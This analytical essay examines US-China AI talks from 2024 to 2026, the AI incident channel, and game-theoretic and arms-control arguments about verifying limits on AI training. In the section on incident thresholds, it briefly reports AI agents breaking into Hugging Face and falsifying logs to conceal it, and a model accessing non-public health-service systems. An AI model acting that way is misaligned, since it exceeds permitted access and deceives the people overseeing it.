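US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the National Security Council and the State Department led the US delegation, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see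 any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

Both governments described the talks more warmly in public. The Americans called them "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, saw the meeting as cautious but meaningful progress because it made AI a standing item in talks between the governments. He also mentioned that the two sides discussed global governance. By April 2025, Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) described the results as modest.

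In Geneva, Chinese officials could not be sure whether the Americans were sincerely concerned about safety or using it to hold China back, and the Americans could not tell whether Chinese indifference was real. Sullivan thought it was, since China cared more about using AI across its economy than about building the most general systems. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubted that China was so uninterested in powerful AI or so unaware of its risks.

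If Sullivan was right, the Geneva talks were not a stag hunt. A government that considers runaway AI an academic worry sees little value in working with others to prevent it, and reassurance about American intentions would not change that.

The two governments still found some agreement. In August 2024, Sullivan met Wang Yi, the foreign minister. Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024) reported that China's account of the meeting indicated a second round of AI talks would follow. In November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Sullivan called "a breaking of the seal" on AI.

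Neither leader had to give up much, since as far as anyone knows, neither country was planning to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. But each might have worried that the other would. Cheap talk should be most useful in cases like this, because both sides want the same thing and only need to hear that from each other.

The second round never took place under Biden. Asia Society says the Geneva channel did not survive the change of US administration, mainly because of who had staffed it. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found little interest.

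### The revival after Mythos

Mythos changed the Trump administration's attitude. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, officials told the Los Angeles Times that the model had alarmed both governments, which were quietly discussing an emergency channel again. At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to restart official talks on AI.

Some Chinese developers had also become more vocal about safety. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, noted in September that the heads of DeepSeek and Z.ai had recently spoken publicly about artificial general intelligence and stressed safety evaluation. This is weak evidence about the Chinese government, but it suggests that the risks seemed less theoretical in China than they had in 2024.

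US willingness to discuss AI with China depended partly on being ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that he did not think the two countries would be having these discussions if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal. In the formula, S is fairly high for a leader because it may lose only part of its lead by holding back alone, so it needs less confidence that the other side will hold back too. A country that is behind needs more, since holding back alone could leave it further behind. Bessent added that the United States would put its own practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world", which fits Krasner's argument about power.

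In July, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, advised both governments to keep the dialogue modest. They recommended exchanging technical practices without negotiation and leaving export controls out of the discussion. They also wanted both delegations to include technical experts alongside senior officials, and cited Geneva as a warning.

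The governments did not meet until 20 September, when Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held economic and trade consultations in New York. Reuters had reported that the two governments were preparing talks devoted exclusively to AI, the first of Trump's second term (Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). On AI, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports only that the two teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues". The US proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

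Trump and Xi met at the White House later that week. A White House fact sheet announced a communication channel for incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House did not say what counts as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue but called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

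The two governments also described the dialogue's purpose differently. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, called it an "important pathway" for global AI governance and said the UN should have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

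### November 2026: the speech and the Shenzhen understanding

Bessent gave the fullest account of the American plans on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and that the planned exchange of good practice would cover testing models and keeping human judgment in command (HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026)). He warned that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences. According to EconoTimes, China's public summary of the dialogue did not list these subjects.

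Bessent said the governments were setting up a direct channel for serious incidents, but VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out that he did not say whether it was working.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. On CNBC the next day, Bessent described their understanding on human control of military AI in two ways. He said at one point that it covered "any military decisions", and at another that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved. An AI system that picked individual targets during a battle might violate the broader version but not the narrower one.

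China's official account was less specific. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported Xi as saying that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi had said much the same in Washington, and the wording could also cover civilian systems such as chatbots.

Trump and Xi left their AI understanding oral, although on the same day they and Vladimir Putin issued a written joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026)). There may be an innocent reason for this, such as a lack of time to settle the wording. But if the two sides later disagree about what they promised on AI, they will have no agreed text to consult.

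It isn't clear that this understanding solves an assurance problem either. Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. If keeping a person involved slows an army down, each side may prefer that only the other side do it. T would then be greater than R, and the oral promise would be a collaboration agreement that neither side can check. If both armies are more afraid of a machine starting a war by mistake than of being slower, R is greater than T and a promise could help.

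It is hard to confirm whether the November round of the dialogue took place. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, and they may regard that as the exchange they had promised. As of 17 November the governments had announced no separate date for the round, and neither appears to have announced a separate session or said that the incident channel is operating.

### What the channel still lacks

The governments have not said publicly what counts as a reportable incident. VOA collected several suggestions from American experts:

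- Paul Triolo, of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission.
- Kyle Chan, of Brookings, expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
- Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thought an incident that affected nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

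These rules would produce different results in real cases. During a safety exercise in 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. That incident would meet Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's. In June, another OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service, though OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. This break-in would not meet Triolo's test because it happened outside the US and China, but the model might have behaved the same way on a Chinese network.

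Even with a threshold, a government can't report an incident it hasn't heard about. Triolo said both countries would first need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents. Lee and Hedlin noted that US federal law has no specific requirement of this kind.

This gap could make having the channel worse than having none in some cases. Suppose an American AI system attacks a Chinese network, and Beijing initially thinks there is a 60% chance that it was an accident. Beijing expects Washington to call after 90% of accidents, and after 30% of deliberate attacks as a cover story. If Washington calls, the probability of an accident rises to (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3), or about 82%. If it doesn't call, the probability falls to (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7), or about 18%.

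These numbers are invented, but the problem is real. Washington might fail to call simply because the company hadn't told it. Before the channel existed, Beijing could have inferred very little from Washington's silence. Now Beijing could take it as a sign of an attack. Governments using a channel therefore need good reporting from their own companies, or at least need to warn each other if that reporting is poor.

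A call's usefulness also depends on how believable the caller is. If an attacker would be just as likely to call as a government that had made a mistake, the probability would stay at 60%. Technical details, such as a record of how the agent escaped and what it did, would make a call harder to fake, but they might also reveal secret methods or unrepaired flaws. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information, and Chan suggested starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive.

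Someone also has to answer the call and know what to do next. Triolo expected both governments to need technical staff for this, but neither has said who they would be. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack a common understanding of how to respond to an alert, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A Chinese expert quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China had the same worry and suggested that the two sides run joint or parallel exercises.

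Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose regular meetings modelled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the US and Chinese armed forces discuss safety at sea. They argue that the two countries can sustain such talks if the meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some value in taking part.

### An assurance arrangement, or just a cheap one?

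The channel may have formed because the two governments have an assurance problem. Neither wants a malfunction to start a conflict, and each would like to know that the other will call. On Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), David Edelman said that unofficial US-China talks on AI and national security rested on mutual interest, not mutual trust. The channel's form also fits Martin's logic, because the governments have arranged to exchange information without setting up inspections or penalties.

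The simpler reading is that the channel formed because it requires almost nothing of either government. Neither has to stop building anything, and both have so far refused to slow development. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might be close to the most the relationship could accommodate. A state that wanted no restraint at all could have agreed to the same channel to make a summit successful.

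The fact that the talks required little of either government can't fully explain their revival. The Geneva dialogue was also undemanding, and the two governments still let it lapse for about two years, so something must have made talks more attractive in 2026. The alarm over Mythos is a good candidate, because it came just before the revival and officials gave it as their reason. It would have raised the value of avoiding an accident, as the assurance model predicts. But Trump and Xi also met three times in 2026 and were trying to stabilise relations in general, so they might have revived an undemanding dialogue anyway.

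There is probably a real but narrow assurance problem, about accidents and misunderstandings, and the channel has probably done little to solve it so far. A government can make an announcement without intending to follow through. Hiring staff, requiring companies to report incidents and running exercises would all take more effort, so a government that only wanted publicity would be less likely to do them.

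The first serious call would be even more revealing, because the caller would have to admit to a rival that it, or one of its companies, had lost control of an AI system. That admission is damaging enough to count as a signal in Kydd's sense, provided the other side can check some of the story.

The channel would also have to stay open during a dispute, and the two countries' record on this is poor. Beijing suspended a military hotline in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The governments agreed to restore it in November 2023 but made little use of it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Their defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss better ways to communicate in a crisis.

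## Collaboration: keeping a rule that each side gains by breaking

Suppose the United States and China went further than an incident channel and promised each other not to train any AI model above an agreed size. Each government might prefer mutual restraint to an unlimited race, but like it even better if only the other side kept the promise. They would then be in a prisoners' dilemma, the same game as in the fishing ground example, where T > R > P > S.

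In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) this way, but they attribute the picture to people who favour racing and then dispute it. They define AGI as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.

If this model is right, a promise alone won't hold. Suppose a state gets 4 if it alone breaks the limit, 3 if both sides keep it, 2 if both break it, and 1 if it alone keeps it. If state 1 believes state 2 will keep its word with probability p, it expects 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p from keeping the limit and 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p from breaking it. Breaking is better by exactly 1, whatever p is. More trust only makes a state more confident that it can take advantage of the other side, whereas in the stag hunt trust gave it a reason to hold back.

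### What repetition changes

Governments deal with each other for years, so a state that cheats today may be worse off later. Suppose the same game repeats every six months, and each state values a payoff in the next period at d times the same payoff now, where d is between 0 and 1. Each state keeps the limit until the first breach, and both develop AI freely from then on.

A state that keeps the limit forever gets

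R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d).

A state that breaks it gets T once and P in every later period:

T + dP + d²P + … = T + dP / (1 − d).

Keeping the limit is at least as good when R / (1 − d) ≥ T + dP / (1 − d). Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) and rearranging gives

d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the right side is (4 − 3) / (4 − 2), or 1/2. A state that cares at least half as much about the next period as about this one can therefore comply with the limit out of self-interest, without a court or world government to enforce it.

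Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If d is 0.9, two states that both follow this strategy get 3/0.1 = 30 each in total. If only one cheats from the start, it gets 4 + 18 = 22 and the other gets 1 + 18 = 19. If both cheat from the start, each gets 20. Each state now does best if both cooperate, but still does better by cheating if the other cheats, so the long-run contest is an assurance problem. By the formula for p*, cooperating is the better choice for a state if the chance that the other will cooperate is above 1/9.

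### Cheating that goes unseen

That calculation assumes that the other side notices a breach after one period and responds in the next. A secret training run could last longer. If cheating goes unseen for k periods, the cheater collects T for all of them before its payoff drops to P, and the condition for keeping the limit becomes

dᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

For the original payoffs, dᵏ must be at least 1/2, so if k is 3, d must be at least about 0.79. The table shows how the minimum d rises as detection slows, and as the temptation grows from 4 to 10 with R and P unchanged.

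| Periods before the other side responds | Minimum d if T = 4 | Minimum d if T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

The contest might also end before cheating is punished. Suppose there is a 20% chance in each period that someone gets so far ahead that nothing the other side does matters. A state with d = 0.9 then has an effective weight of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The agreement holds if cheating stays hidden for two periods, since 0.72² is about 0.52, but fails if it stays hidden for three, since 0.72³ is about 0.37.

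Even this may be too optimistic, because it assumes the contest is equally likely to end whether or not anyone cheats. A secret project would presumably bring the end closer and leave the cheater ahead. In the extreme case, the cheater wins a permanent lead and gets T forever. Cheating is then worth 4 / (1 − d) and continued cooperation 3 / (1 − d), so cheating is worth more however much the cheater cares about the future.

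Much therefore depends on how long a lead would last. If the loser could catch up within a few years, it could still retaliate, so the threat of retaliation would still deter. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that AGI would give its owner a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate the world completely. People who favour racing often assume that it would.

### Why states refuse inspectors

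Inspection is the obvious remedy for slow detection. If inspectors could spot cheating early enough for the other side to respond before the cheater gained anything, k would be 0. Since d⁰ = 1, the condition would hold for any d.

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of secret cheating can't fully explain why rivals seldom limit their weapons, because a state can prove it is complying by giving the other side enough access to its territory. In their model, one state can arm and the other can monitor it. If monitoring had no military side effects, the two would always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

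This holds even if the cheater could arm quickly and its rival only slowly. With perfect monitoring, the rival would learn of a breach at once and be no worse off than if there had been no deal. Both sides can therefore try a deal, and they save the cost of an arms race if it works.

But inspectors looking for banned weapons may learn other things, such as where a base is vulnerable to attack. A workable deal must be transparent enough for the watching state to catch cheating, and secure enough that the watching state would not rather use what it learns to attack or build up its own forces. For instance, suppose deterrence requires a 70% chance of catching a breach in each period, but any access that gives more than a 60% chance also reveals enough to make an attack worthwhile. No level of inspection then satisfies both states, even though both would prefer a deal to an arms race.

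Iraq is the clearest case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself, because the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. He lived in the palaces that were large enough to hide weapons work, and the security office that concealed the weapons programmes also guarded his life. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

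The Soviet and American talks on intermediate-range missiles show how changing the inspection method can help rivals reach an agreement. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviets refused, and American officials later realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would expose stealth technology and other secrets. Later in the decade, the negotiators settled for narrower access. They agreed to use a sensor at one factory that could distinguish banned missiles from permitted ones as they left, without revealing the permitted missiles' design. Both governments knew that some violations might go undetected, but they signed the treaty in 1987.

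Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. According to Coe and Vaynman, this was because spies could watch a battleship being built, while limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors. Britain's Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries, but the theory still rests on a few cases that Coe and Vaynman chose and on their reading of what officials feared. The naval case is less clear-cut than they suggest. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) reports that two American aircraft carriers came closer to 36,000 tons than to the permitted 33,000. The Japanese cruiser Atago exceeded its announced size by 20%, and the United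 States missed most of Japan's violations.

Coe and Vaynman accept that spies could miss small excesses, but think these mattered little because a large excess would have been obvious. Downs and colleagues, citing the historian Robert Kaufman, add that American politics discouraged a response even to violations that officials knew about or suspected. In the formula, k should therefore run until the other side responds, not just until it detects the violation.

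### What a good record of compliance can hide

Most states keep most of their treaties, although few treaties threaten serious punishment. In the 1990s, a group of scholars concluded from this that enforcement mattered little, and that ambiguity and lack of capacity caused most violations. Downs and colleagues agreed that compliance was high but disputed that this showed enforcement mattered little. They compared this reasoning to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that stops rehearsing may make no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they tend to avoid those they expect to break.

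In one example, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff without a treaty, and d is 0.95. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs only two periods of retaliation to deter cheating. No punishment, even a permanent one, can sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Deeper treaties need longer punishments because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty.

The training limit works the same way. Let d be 0.9, and suppose the two states return to cooperation after a fixed period of punishment. With T = 4, a cheater gains 1 immediately and then loses 1 in each punishment period, so two periods are enough to deter it (0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71). With T = 10, it gains 7 immediately, and deterring it takes 15 periods. If a period is six months, the injured state has to threaten more than seven years of unrestricted competition, which would hurt both states.

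The historical evidence mostly fits. SALT II, a US-Soviet agreement on nuclear arms, cut the number of launchers but would have let total nuclear weapons rise by 50–70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. World trade agreements did become deeper, and governments also strengthened enforcement by removing the losing side's power to veto a ruling.

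The 1987 missile treaty and the later cuts in strategic weapons fit the argument poorly, since both were deep and neither provided for much enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was changing so much that it's hard to know what the country would have built without a treaty. That may be true, but every estimate of depth faces the same difficulty, and a sceptic could say they raise it only where the evidence goes against them.

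Their argument implies that we should not infer much from governments keeping their present promises about AI. If the United States and China agreed to cap training runs at twice the size of any their companies planned, both would comply for years without inspections, but the cap would do nothing until someone wanted to exceed it.

### What different limits would require

A limit could apply to the number of AI chips a state operates, to the size of a training run, or to the release of models that haven't passed agreed tests. Chips are the easiest of these to count, but a strict cap on them would also hold back hospitals, banks and everyone else who uses AI. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes this as a general dilemma, in which states may want to limit a technology's military uses without giving up its civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman point out that the interwar powers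 could have made cheating easy to see by banning all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones, but at a high economic cost.

A limit on training would do less damage to ordinary users, but inspectors would have to distinguish training from *inference*, the running of a finished model, which can use the same chips. A limit on deployment is easy to check where a company sells a model to the public, since the other government can try to buy it. Internal use by a company or an army is much harder to check.

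Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide checking these rules into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that the computing a state has declared was what the state claims, and that the state is not doing any large-scale computing it hasn't declared. Even then, inspectors would know only that the state had met a technical rule, not whether a model below some size is safe.

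### What inspectors can check today

Large data centres are hard to hide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* presents satellite images as one independent check among several. TechSpot reported that the research group Epoch AI uses such images to estimate a site's power demand from the number and size of its cooling fans. Inspectors could also visit sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as deployable now, though visits need a lot of staff and can't provide continuous monitoring.

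*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that researchers can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced so far to the company that owns them. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, which would leave something like a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough and very high ceiling on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Hiding a site as powerful as 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, would be difficult, but the paper doesn't rule it out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips because finding rogue data centres looks so hard.

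Some of the methods needed to verify an AI agreement may be developed for other reasons. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes remote video inspections to check that exported chips are where the buyer says they are. The United States could use these inspections to enforce its export controls, and governments could later adapt them for such an agreement.

Power use can reveal what the chips in a declared data centre are doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that a meter outside the chips could detect training hidden in a workload declared as inference. The best method of evasion escaped detection in about one run in seven after a day, and needed 93% more computing to get the same result. These findings are encouraging, but they apply only to *synchronous* training, in which the chips work in step, and to sites where inspectors have already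 installed a meter.

Like the sensor at the missile factory, a meter of this kind checks one fact about the work inside and reveals fairly little about the models, so it may ease the conflict between transparency and security. Access to the chips' own records would leave less room for error, but could expose the models, data and code that a government most wants to protect. Baker and colleagues want methods that keep such information confidential, but note that many have yet to be built or tested.

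*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary paper, lists "verification impossibility" among the reasons AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that "impossibility" is too strong for large declared data centres, though it may be nearly accurate for some other activities.

Better algorithms are one of these. A researcher can develop an idea on a small number of chips, and satellites or meters may not detect the work. As algorithms improve, a company can also build a more capable model without exceeding a fixed limit on computing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways of checking limits on research, including ways of finding covert projects, but these are candidate methods and still far from a working system.

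Secret projects are the other main gap. Baker and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff and using intelligence agencies. Governments could start all three soon, but how well they would work depends on how many people know about a project and how loyal those people are. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that public information doesn't show how small a site intelligence agencies could detect by combining all their methods, so only the agencies could estimate k with much confidence.

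Verification therefore seems good enough for some rules but not others. Power meters and regular visits might be enough to maintain a limit on very large training runs at known sites. A ban on research, or a cap low enough for a hidden cluster to exceed, would depend much more on informants and spies.

### Calls for a slower pace

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, which it could do alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

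The same month, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill all humans, NDTV reported. But ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

*Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (Atlantic Council, 2026) reports that worries about catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for that month's US-China summit. The summit produced no limit on AI development. Trump said afterwards that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News), and he vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press). Chinese officials spoke of human control and a central role for the UN, neither of which would require anyone to slow down.

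### Fear of cheating, or no wish for the rule?

Companies that want to slow down together but do little alone could well be facing a collaboration or an assurance problem. Whether governments face one is less clear. A government might refuse a limit because it expects the other side to cheat, because it doesn't want inspectors in its data centres, or because it would rather race even if everyone else kept the rule. In the last case the problem is deadlock, which better verification would not solve.

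Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* similarly argues that, for arms control in general, we need to know whether both sides are open to an agreement before asking how to enforce it, and they don't seem to be at present.

Baker and colleagues offered some evidence of fear in 2025, writing that lawmakers in both countries appeared to be retreating from stricter rules because each government wanted to avoid falling behind. But fear of falling behind is not quite the same as fear that the other side will cheat. A state might reject even a perfectly verified limit, either because it is ahead and would give up its lead or because it is behind and could never catch up.

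Several kinds of evidence would help to separate these motives:

- **Conditional offers.** A government that fears cheating can say that it would accept a limit if it could check the other side. One that doesn't want the limit has less reason to name a condition that its rival might meet.
- **Spending on verification.** Developing power meters and training inspectors makes sense for a government that wants a limit it can trust. This is weaker evidence for the United States, which could also use some of the same tools to police chip exports.
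- **A change of position when checks improve.** A proposed US-Soviet freeze failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded after satellites made it easier to count missiles. Coe and Vaynman take this as a sign that monitoring had been the obstacle.
- **Attitudes to safety rules at home.** If a government rejects even rules that would barely slow its companies down, foreign cheating is probably not its main concern.

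On this evidence, Trump's refusal looks more like a lack of interest than a fear of cheating. He did not raise verification as a condition in his public remarks, and Axios reported in September that he considered a strong, smart president the only guardrail AI needed. But leaders sometimes reject in public what they would consider in private, and his emphasis on beating China fits either motive.

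China's position is harder to read. Its officials have treated American proposals to limit a capability as a possible trap, which suggests distrust, but a country trying to catch up also has reasons to dislike a freeze.

One government could learn more about the other by offering a limit on very large training runs and opening its own sites to inspection first. If the other refused to open its sites in return, its motive would still be unclear, because a state can refuse inspectors even when it has no weapons programme to hide, as Iraq did. Refusing even a few power meters outside the chips would be more informative, because the meters would reveal little else.

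## Suasion and deadlock: when one side does not want the rule

Inspections and power meters can help when two governments both want a rule but fear each other's cheating. They do little when one government has little interest in the rule. That government may still join if another makes joining worthwhile (a suasion problem), but if nobody can offer it enough, the result is deadlock.

Suppose two allied states make the machines that print computer chips. One, the leader, wants to keep the machines from a rival. The other, the follower, fears the rival less and earns good money selling to it. The payoffs are amounts, and the leader's is listed first.

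| | Follower restricts exports | Follower keeps selling |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader restricts exports** | 5, 3 | 3, 4 |
| **Leader keeps selling** | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |

The leader restricts its exports whatever the follower does, because restricting gets it 5 instead of 2 if the follower joins and 3 instead of 1 if the follower stays out. The follower keeps selling whatever the leader does, because selling gets it 4 instead of 3 if the leader restricts and 2 instead of 1 if the leader doesn't. The only equilibrium is the top right cell, where the leader restricts alone and the follower picks up some of the customers the leader loses. The political scientist Michael Zürn called this a "Rambo game" and thought it the least likely of the four types to produce a regime.

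The leader can't credibly threaten to drop its own controls unless the follower joins, because the follower knows that dropping them would reduce the leader's payoff from 3 to 1. The leader therefore has to change the follower's payoff, usually by linking the issue to another, such as aid or trade. Stein's earlier article *The Politics of Linkage* (1980) used two-by-two games to distinguish coerced and threat-induced linkage of this kind from mutual linkage.

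### Paying and pressing

If the follower joins, it loses 1 and the leader gains 2, so a side payment of between 1 and 2 leaves both better off. With a payment of 1.5, the leader gets 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 and the follower gets 3 + 1.5 = 4.5.

A penalty of more than 1 for staying out would also make the follower join, but the follower would then get 3, less than the 4 it had before the threat. The leader would get the full 5. Leaders should therefore like penalties and followers should resent them, even when both methods produce the same export controls.

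But a follower will ignore a threatened penalty if it expects the leader to back down. If punishing the follower lowers the leader's payoff by 0.5 through lost trade, then once the threat has failed, the leader gets 3 by backing down and 2.5 by punishing. The leader can make the threat more believable by passing a law that makes the penalty automatic, or by having a reputation to protect with other followers.

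Payments have a different weakness, which is that the follower still gains by cheating once it has the money. Suppose the leader pays x in every period and stops k periods after the follower starts to sell in secret. The follower gains 1 in each of those k periods and loses x − 1 in every later one. If it values the next period at d times the present one, it keeps the bargain when

x ≥ 1 / dᵏ.

With d at 0.9, the payment must be at least 1.11 if the leader finds out after one period and 1.88 if the leader finds out after six. At seven periods the follower would need 2.09, which is more than the leader gains from the bargain. A suasion problem settled with money therefore needs monitoring, much as a collaboration problem does.

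### Why the leader runs the bargain

Martin's logic predicts that a leader will design and pay for an arrangement of this kind. The leader may have to reward one ally and pressure another, so a rule that treated every member alike would hinder it. Martin also sees NATO's budget as a suasion game, in which the United States contributed a disproportionate share because of its greater power.

The leader may still want the arrangement to look multilateral, because a government that gives up exports can more easily defend a joint decision at home than an American instruction. A committee vote can also be a real concession, because it gives the follower some say over what it must stop selling. Lipson (1999), in *The Reincarnation of CoCom*, describes the political scientist Joseph Grieco's similar argument that weaker states seek "voice opportunities" in an institution to protect themselves from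 domination by stronger partners.

### CoCom

CoCom, the Western export-control committee that Martin used as her example, began work in January 1950 with seven members, including the United States, Britain and France. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by the US Office of Technology Assessment, it had no founding treaty and probably no written understanding. Its members decided unanimously and in secret what to keep from the communist bloc. Publicity might have forced some of them to leave, because of opposition at home or conflicts with their own laws.

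American aid held the committee together at first. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion, and the profit on that trade must have been much smaller. But this comparison overstates the side payment, because the United States also gave the aid to rebuild and defend Europe and would not have withdrawn all of it over a shipment of machine tools.

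Congress added a penalty in the Battle Act of 1951, which provided for ending aid to countries that sold restricted goods to the communist bloc. The president could continue the aid if stopping it would clearly harm American security, and no president ever cut off a country's aid under the act. When an ally wanted to sell a restricted item, CoCom could grant an exception, which gave the president grounds to continue the aid. The threat may have deterred some sales, but the United States plainly did not want to carry it out.

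The followers also got a shorter list. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* estimates that it fell from 285 embargoed items in January 1952 to 118 in July 1958. European pressure and the end of the Korean War both contributed, so the allies' bargaining power explains only part of the decline.

By 1955 Western Europe's trade with the East was worth more than American aid. CoCom lasted until March 1994, although a simple suasion model implies that the followers would leave as the aid shrank. In 1979 CoCom's European and Japanese members still thought it useful, even though the United States had lost whatever economic leverage it once had.

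The followers may have come to share more of the American worry about Soviet weapons. Unanimity also let each member block new controls, and regular meetings let it check that its competitors were not selling what it had given up selling. This need to check on competitors reflects a collaboration problem among the followers, which the two-player game leaves out.

Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, found something similar in economic sanctions. Of 110 cases, 61 had no cooperation between the main sanctioning state and others, and only ten had significant cooperation. Coalitions without the support of an international organisation tended to fall apart as members broke their promises. Organisations helped more by reassuring governments about each other, helping them resist pressure at home and providing side payments than by punishing defectors. The finding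 applies only partly to export controls, because sanctions are meant to change a country's policy, while export controls are meant to keep something from it.

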